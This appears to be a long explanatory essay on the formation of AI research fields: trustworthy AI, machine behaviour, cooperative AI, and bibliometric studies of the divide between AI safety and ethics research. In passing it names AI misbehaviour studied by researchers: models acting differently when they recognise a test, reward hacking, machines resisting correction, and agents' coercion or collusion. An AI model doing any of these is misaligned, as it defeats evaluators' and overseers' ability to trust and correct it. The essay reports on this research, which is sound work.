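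Another reply is that trust is broader than Baier allows. C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts a rope this way, and may feel betrayed if it snaps. Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed a more practical version at FAccT in 2021, in which people trust an AI system to do something specific, such as perform equally well for all groups, and the system is trustworthy if it can keep to that "contract". This fits how engineers talk, and computer scientists were writing about trustworthy computing by about 2000. But once the contract is specific, calling the system "reliable at this task under these conditions" means the same thing and is less confusing.

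Metzinger's objection seems right about ordinary language but less damaging to the research than he suggests. Researchers can test the X-ray program without a theory of trust. The vagueness of "trustworthy" does matter for the field as a whole, because a newcomer can't tell from the word what to study.

### Do researchers belong to it?

There is no good survey of how these researchers describe themselves, so the evidence is indirect. TAILOR's members were mostly specialists in logic, learning and optimisation, the people at SaTML are largely security researchers, and TRAILS draws on fairness and law. Most had a discipline before the calls for proposals appeared, and most still publish in it. This is close to what Rip and Voß would predict of an umbrella term. Researchers can use the term without being cynical. A mathematician who proves that small changes to an image cannot alter a program's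 answer can fairly claim to be working on trustworthy AI, even if they would have done the same work under another heading.

SaTML shows that some researchers will use the word "trustworthy" without a grant that requires it, although "secure" comes first in the conference's title and describes more of its papers. On balance, researchers seem to adopt the name "trustworthy AI" mostly for funders and officials, while a smaller group in machine-learning security meets under it.

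The law can keep the name "trustworthy AI" in use for longer than most grants could. By July 2026 the European committee had published 18 standards, including one on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and was preparing 35 more (Portail Qualité). People are needed to write these standards, teach them and audit companies against them. Carmakers' engineers already had hazard analysis when they began writing standards for AI, whereas EU legislators created the duty in the AI Act first and expected the method to follow. They postponed the duty when the method was not ready in time.

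Legal duties can therefore keep a profession employed without a shared method, at least for a while, because companies will pay for paperwork that protects them, but a research field needs a shared method. If Part 5 gives laboratories a defensible way to choose tests and limits before December 2027, students will have a method specific to trustworthy AI to learn. If it only requires companies to document whatever they chose, compliance departments will do the work, and researchers will continue to publish on robustness as security, statistics or safety engineering.

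## Machine behaviour and cooperative AI: two proposals announced in Nature

Researchers proposed machine behaviour and cooperative AI in two *Nature* articles, whereas governments gave trustworthy AI its name and most of its money. In April 2019, Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors called for a science that would study AI systems much as biologists study animals. In May 2021, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, and five co-authors called for research on how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Their article also announced a foundation with $15 million for the subject.

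### Four questions from the study of animals

Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, had helped create the Moral Machine. Around 2017 he began asking why only computer scientists were studying algorithms, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He recruited co-authors from economics, sociology, anthropology and evolutionary biology as well as computing.

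Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) begin their argument in *Machine behaviour* with the fact that the people who study an AI system are usually the people who built it. Builders mostly want to know whether the system does its job, and they seldom have training in behavioural experiments or in inferring causes from observation. Behavioural scientists have this training but often cannot judge the technology. Companies also keep their code and data secret, so outsiders may have to study a system only through its inputs and outputs, roughly as biologists have always had to study animals.

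The framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. He thought a full explanation of a behaviour should cover its mechanism, development, function and evolution.

For a machine, mechanism means how the system produces the behaviour in a given situation. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues deliberately trained a flawed program to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Their method for explaining the program's answers showed that it relied on the snow. Development means how the system acquired the behaviour. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues examined a program that had learned word meanings from a huge sample of web text and found that it associated women's names with family and men's names with careers.

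Function is about why a behaviour spreads. In surveys that Rahwan and two colleagues published in 2016, most people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. Carmakers would therefore have a reason to copy the protective design. Evolution is about what a system inherits from earlier ones. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer and two colleagues drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers often make new models by adapting old ones. The adapted models tended to lose support for languages other than English and to have shorter model cards.

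Researchers can ask each question about one machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. One study of a group found that some programs that edit Wikipedia had spent years undoing one another's changes, although each worked as its maker intended.

The framework is useful for sorting studies, but a newcomer cannot learn from it how to do one. It is also very broad, and researchers were already doing much of the work it covers under other names. Four of the five studies above came out before the article, and *Gender Shades* would also fit the framework.

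### Who uses the name

Rahwan moved to Berlin, where he directs the Center for Humans and Machines. Machine behaviour is the centre's main focus, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*. His group at MIT had received money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which also helped pay for the first FAT\* conference. A Max Planck director normally has a secure budget until retirement, but the institute does not have to appoint a successor in the same subject. The field's best-known home is therefore secure for years but depends heavily on one person.

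Rahwan's website lists seven papers under the heading *Machine Behavior*, five from 2018 to 2021 and two from 2026. Both recent papers are about how language models affect research on people, for example when chatbots contaminate online studies. The list is probably selective, but it does not look like the output of a fast-growing speciality. OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency*, teaching material from another Max Planck institute, also uses the name.

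Hundreds of papers cite the *Nature* article, but citing it is much easier than joining the field. In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), Milena Tsvetkova and three colleagues write that their approach "extends and complements" the study of machine behaviour. But they use a different name for their own subject, and the journal version, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), calls for a new sociology. Tsvetkova had led the study of the Wikipedia programs, which fits the 2019 proposal very well, yet she built on the proposal without adopting its name. This single case doesn't show how many of the other citing papers adopted it.

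### Machine psychology and evaluation

The behavioural study of AI has grown greatly since 2019, mostly under other names. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" for research that gives language models the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Rahwan and colleagues had already suggested using techniques from psychology to study algorithms. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published an early example, also in 2023. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many short verbal problems, but small changes to the wording could make its answers much worse, and it failed a test of causal reasoning. A single benchmark score would have hidden this pattern.

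Evaluation is a much larger activity. AI companies, the British AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR test what models can do. Increasingly, they also test what models tend to do, including whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Evaluators of AI models seem to have arrived independently at questions and methods similar to those in the 2019 proposal, so their work doesn't look like a case of absorption either. They mostly come from machine learning and AI safety, and companies would have had to test their models anyway. Most evaluators study one model at a time, while "Machine behaviour" gave equal weight to groups of machines and to machines living among people. A supporter of the proposal could still reasonably claim this work as its success, because researchers now routinely observe models and experiment on them, some of these researchers are psychologists,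 and some work outside the companies that build the models. Rahwan and colleagues deserve credit for seeing the need early, but they did not found the field that met it.

### The four capacities of cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the second proposal more fully. Dafoe and seven researchers with posts at DeepMind prepared it for a NeurIPS workshop. They criticised AI research for paying too much attention to games such as chess and Go, which leave no room for cooperation because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a rough analysis of citations to work on multi-agent situations, work on pure conflict received 10 to 15 percent of the citations in machine-learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics.

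Dafoe and colleagues were wary of creating another umbrella term, and warned that without a precise scope the name might become hard to distinguish from "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". They also distinguished their subject from alignment. Two shopping agents could each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still fail to agree on a sale that would benefit both owners. Researchers in cooperative AI take the owners' aims as given and look for ways for the agents to reach the deal.

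Cooperation requires four capacities, which driverless cars illustrate. A car needs understanding to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not noticed it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. It needs commitment to cut across a busy lane, because the car in that lane will make room only if the first one is bound to keep moving. Institutions are the rules that govern drivers, such as the convention about which side to drive on and congestion charges.

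### How a commitment changes a game

Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, use AI agents that can share or withhold information about road closures. Sharing helps the other company but slightly hurts the one that shares. The payoffs below, with A's first, are those Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A withholds | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

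If B shares, A gets 1.5 by withholding and 1 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −0.5 by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although both could have had 1 by sharing. Better understanding or more talk will not help, because each agent already knows everything about the game.

Now suppose that A can bind itself to share if and only if B shares. Each then gets 1 if B shares and 0 if B withholds, so B shares and both gain. The commitment must be conditional because if A bound itself to share regardless of what B did, B would withhold and get 1.5, leaving A with −0.5.

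B also has to believe A's promise. If B shares first, A can gain 0.5 by breaking its word, so A must stand to lose more than 0.5 by doing so, perhaps through a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation. Software may eventually be better than people at making believable promises, because one program could in principle inspect another's code.

The ability to make commitments, which rescues the delivery companies, can also be used for threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can visibly lock the steering wheel forces the other to swerve and gets 1.5, but if both lock their wheels, they crash. Dafoe and colleagues list coercion and collusion among the risks of their own programme, and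 the Cooperative AI Foundation later funded a project to measure coercive capabilities.

### The foundation's money

The 2020 paper led to the foundation's creation, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The foundation's donor was the Center on Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict and was an early investor in Anthropic (EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a trustee of the foundation until March 2025.

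The $15 million was a promise to pay in instalments, not an endowment, which a charity invests so that it can live off the returns. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* records no endowment income from 2022 to 2024, and total income of about £2 million to £2.4 million a year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records that Macroscopic paid $3 million that year, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At that year's exchange rate, the $3 million was nearly all of the charity's income.

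The first major grant, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and the same donor gave the laboratory another $3 million directly (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*). By the end of 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants worth about $3 million. Two went to projects involving David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who had both co-written the machine behaviour article. Only four of the 12 projects had "cooperative AI" in their titles. Established professors can support several proposed fields without changing what they call their work.

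Newcomers have had more reason to identify with the name "cooperative AI". The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school had 46 students in 2024 and more than 65 in 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025)). The foundation chose 16 of 150 applicants for its first doctoral fellowship and fully funded eight of the 16. By September 2026, its blog also listed another summer school, a second group of doctoral fellows and a first fellowship in Africa.

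It also ran contests at NeurIPS, which gave students a way to show skill in the field. In 2023 entrants had to train agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated worlds, and 117 teams made 672 submissions. The 2024 contest used language models in text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. It attracted 197 participants, and 15 of their 878 submissions beat the organisers' best agent.

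The foundation found it harder to award research grants. It received just over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three, with two more under revision. It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve, so it could have funded more. At that point, the field probably lacked suitable proposals more than money. The foundation responded by describing what it wanted more precisely and adding a grant for early-career researchers.

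### What money can explain

The proposals for machine behaviour and cooperative AI both appeared in *Nature*, and both asked several disciplines to work together. Cooperative AI also came with a foundation, and it now has summer schools, fellows and contests under its name. Much of that is clearly the effect of money, since venues and stipends need funding, so the comparison is less of a natural experiment than it first appears.

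The same $15 million might not have done as much for machine behaviour. Cooperative AI could draw on decades of research on multi-agent systems, and its games have payoffs, so organisers can run a contest and score the entries. It is much less obvious what a machine behaviour contest would measure. Cooperative AI also benefited from timing, because companies began to deploy AI agents in large numbers a few years after its article appeared, which made the subject urgent. The same boom led evaluators to take over the subject of machine behaviour. The donor already cared about conflict between AI systems, and that interest may have helped cooperative AI in ways beyond the money. TAILOR, the European network for trustworthy AI, received a roughly similar sum and left much less of a community behind, so the amount of funding cannot be the whole explanation.

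### If Macroscopic stopped paying

At its 2024 rate of spending, the foundation's reserves would have lasted about 19 months. If it had stopped making grants and running events and paid only its general costs, the reserves would have lasted about four and a half years. The four-year commitment included 2024, so it should run out by the end of 2027 unless Macroscopic renews it.

The trustees seem to know this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, asked for someone who could build "a diversified funding base". It also warned that the foundation might have to change its basic understanding of what cooperative AI means. Brigit Goebelbecker, from the British AI Security Institute, got the job and was due to start in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

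Other funders have appeared. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, offered up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents. Single grants can reach $1 million, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Cooperative AI researchers know this problem well, but the partners presented it as AI safety. They called the programme *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) uses similar language.

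Without Macroscopic's funding, most of the research would probably continue, because the professors have permanent posts and the field of multi-agent systems has had its own conference since 2002. The summer schools and fellowships would be at greater risk, and they do the most to make students think of themselves as cooperative AI researchers. If the foundation had to replace that funding soon, it would probably have to present more of its work as AI safety.

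## What counts of papers and collaborations show

Researchers can present a cooperative AI project as AI safety when a funder prefers that name, so names are an unreliable guide to who belongs to which field. Several researchers have instead counted co-authorships, papers in one field that mention the other, and uses of certain words. Most of these studies compare AI safety with "AI ethics", a heading that covers algorithmic fairness and much of the work on responsible and trustworthy AI.

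### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences were general AI conferences such as NeurIPS, five covered language research, and the others were FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". In a trial, the search wrongly accepted about half of the unrelated papers, so they had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else.

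Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and 609 contained both. The ethics terms included "machine ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", so the study cannot distinguish between those fields.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a link joins two people who have written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1 percent. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure was 68.2 percent.

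The overall figure is higher than either group's own because a link between the groups lowers the figure for both but is counted only once in the total. Out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the groups. People showed a large preference for their own side, since about 83 of the 100 links stayed within a group, compared with about 51 if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

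This arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one side, but Roytburg and Miller class 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, as mixed. A "pure" safety author's papers contain only safety terms, so that person cannot have written with a pure ethics author, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17 links between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation somehow assigned to a side. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics, but many of those people have probably done some of both.

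### Five steps through the network

The same network shows how far apart researchers are. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
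| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers kept every author and link in place, randomly reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels 1,000 times, and measured again each time. With shuffled labels, 21.5 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9 percent in the real network, a difference too large to be due to chance.

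The difference is still modest, and the table only partly fits the picture of two tight communities. At five steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. People in AI ethics come from law, sociology and philosophy as well as computing, and they may have fewer co-authors in common. Their field seems to rely more on shared conferences than on shared papers. By seven steps, the gap between the cross-field figure and the average within the two fields had shrunk to one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

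Shuffling the labels also makes the divide look somewhat bigger than it is. Authors get their labels from the same papers that create the links, so five people who write two safety papers together, and nothing else in the collection, automatically produce ten links within safety. Shuffling scatters their labels, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled one even if nobody avoided the other field. A comparison with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as translation and question answering, would have helped, because specialists in any subject tend to write with one another.

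Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was 52.9 percent even with shuffled labels, because a few prolific people have so many co-authors that they would connect almost any two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1 percent of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so the test had removed all of them, and the share fell to zero in the shuffled network too.

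The study leaves out preprints, partly because they had not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. It also leaves out forum posts and company reports. These omissions affect safety more than ethics, because so much alignment research has appeared on the Alignment Forum or as preprints. Including that research might well widen the gap, since the people who publish there often have the least reason to attend FAccT.

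The study shows that people mostly write papers with others on their own side, and that the two sides are further apart than would be expected by chance. Its evidence that a few people are essential to connecting the two sides is weak. Half of the regular authors are classed as mixed, so the sides are not completely separate.

### Whether the fields mention each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, later covered some of the missing preprints in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They compared 1,775 papers from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, including work from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics.

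The study used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged, and 95.4 percent of all papers did. The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score cannot show that the lack of engagement was deliberate. For example, a researcher who has found a better way to train a classifier on noisy data has no particular reason to discuss police use of face recognition.

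Of the remaining 163 papers, only 32 attacked the other field's whole way of looking at AI, and 26 of those came from the ethics side. The public quarrel over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is therefore rare in the research papers. Another 59 papers tried to bring the fields together, most often on value alignment, for example by using a safety method such as reward modelling to study whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attacks, a subject that a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

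### What peer-reviewed safety papers are about

The same two researchers had already reviewed the safety literature on its own in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025). They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a motive and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

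The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for instance how to train a program on data with some wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contained most of the subjects MIRI cared about, such as machines that resist correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering work of making technology reliable, and that people who doubt the risk of extinction have a place in the field.

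Their evidence supports the second point better than the first. Searching for "robust" returns many papers on robustness, and many of the people who wrote them would probably have done the same work if nobody had coined the term "AI safety". The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the forums and most preprints. It measures how much reliability research fits a broad definition of AI safety, like the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, but it is a poor guide to what people in safety organisations work on. The 2026 study reused this collection, so some of its "disengaged" safety papers are ordinary robustness papers.

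### Why collaboration is difficult

Counts of papers cannot explain why researchers stay apart. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics that year and interviewed 17 of them. They asked mainly about research on human subjects, such as experiments with users or interviews with people harmed by AI. Thirty-two of the 93 did mainly technical work, 26 studied how AI and society affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral or philosophical questions.

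All the groups wanted more research on people than they were doing. Technical researchers valued it less than those who studied society did, and they collaborated across disciplines least often. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of people.

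Others described pressure from supervisors and colleagues. A doctoral student whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she expected her colleagues to take her less seriously if she did them. Nobody in these examples was hostile to the other field, but these pressures kept them in their own.

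Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people, 77 of whom named more than one research area. That count may overstate how much safety and ethics researchers mix, because someone who works on both technical alignment and AI governance would count as having two areas without ever having worked on fairness. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of IASEAI, the association that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably contains more people willing to collaborate than usual. Even there, one interviewee thought the attempts to bridge the two "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups "have money and presence".

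### How a word can look like a community

Nobody seems to have tracked the names "machine ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" year by year in a single database. The existing counts, including the AI Index's yearly tally of responsible AI papers, cover different things, and the names overlap. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of publication patterns, defines its subject as a combination of explainable, trustworthy and ethical AI, so a count using that definition would include much of the work on trustworthy AI. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) places "responsible AI" among the more specialised topics that became prominent in 2023 and 2024, after years of broader discussion of AI and ethics. This is evidence that the phrase spread, but it doesn't show whether the people using it read one another's work.

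Trustworthy AI has the most thorough count. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 words from the NIST framework, such as "safety", "bias" and "reliability". They found at least one in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent, and the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a whole since 2016. A funder could easily mistake these papers for the work of a huge and thriving field.

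The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each word. About half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safer, including one on detecting whether workers were wearing safety helmets. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination. One "resilience" paper was about monitoring pigs. Probasco and colleagues did not consider trustworthy AI a research area, although they thought explainable AI had become one.

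*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) used a better method. On a map that groups papers by who cites whom, it found only 18 groups in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the 13 words. Six were about attacks on AI systems, and others covered explainable AI, differential privacy and algorithmic fairness. These specialities have their own names and problems, and "trustworthy AI" is a label that other people can apply to them.

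"Reliability" appeared in 15,103 citation groups and "fairness" in only 958. Toney and Probasco suggest that researchers everywhere want reliable systems, while fairness is a subject that particular people study. That is probably right, though a rarer word will appear in fewer groups anyway. Calls for papers at 11 leading AI conferences support their view. None named fairness in 2019 and seven did in 2021, whereas reliability was missing despite being one of the most common words in the papers. Organisers who list a topic need reviewers who can judge it, so a listing is better evidence of a community than a word in an abstract. Officials have different priorities. Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) found in *Trust Issues* that "accountability" was among the most frequent of these terms in five governments' policy documents and the rarest in research.

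Counts of AI safety papers vary just as widely with the method:

| What the researchers counted | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mostly peer-reviewed work from two databases, to November 2023 | 383 |
| The same collection plus work from 35 laboratories and researchers, to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Papers with only safety terms at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 |
| English-language articles over five years | about 30,000 |

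The last figure comes from *Who cares about trust?*, a post by ETO, the Georgetown University project that runs the citation map. It works out at 6,000 articles a year. That is more than four for each of the roughly 1,400 people counted in identifiable safety organisations and teams, and many of them write no papers, so most of the articles must come from people outside that group.

Keyword counts can also miss a community. An alignment researcher may write about reward hacking without using the word "alignment", and databases of journals and conferences don't include posts on the Alignment Forum. Machine ethicists publish in philosophy, robotics and computing, which databases cover unevenly. When Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for papers on implementing machine ethics, the same query returned 237 results in Scopus and 18 in Web of Science.
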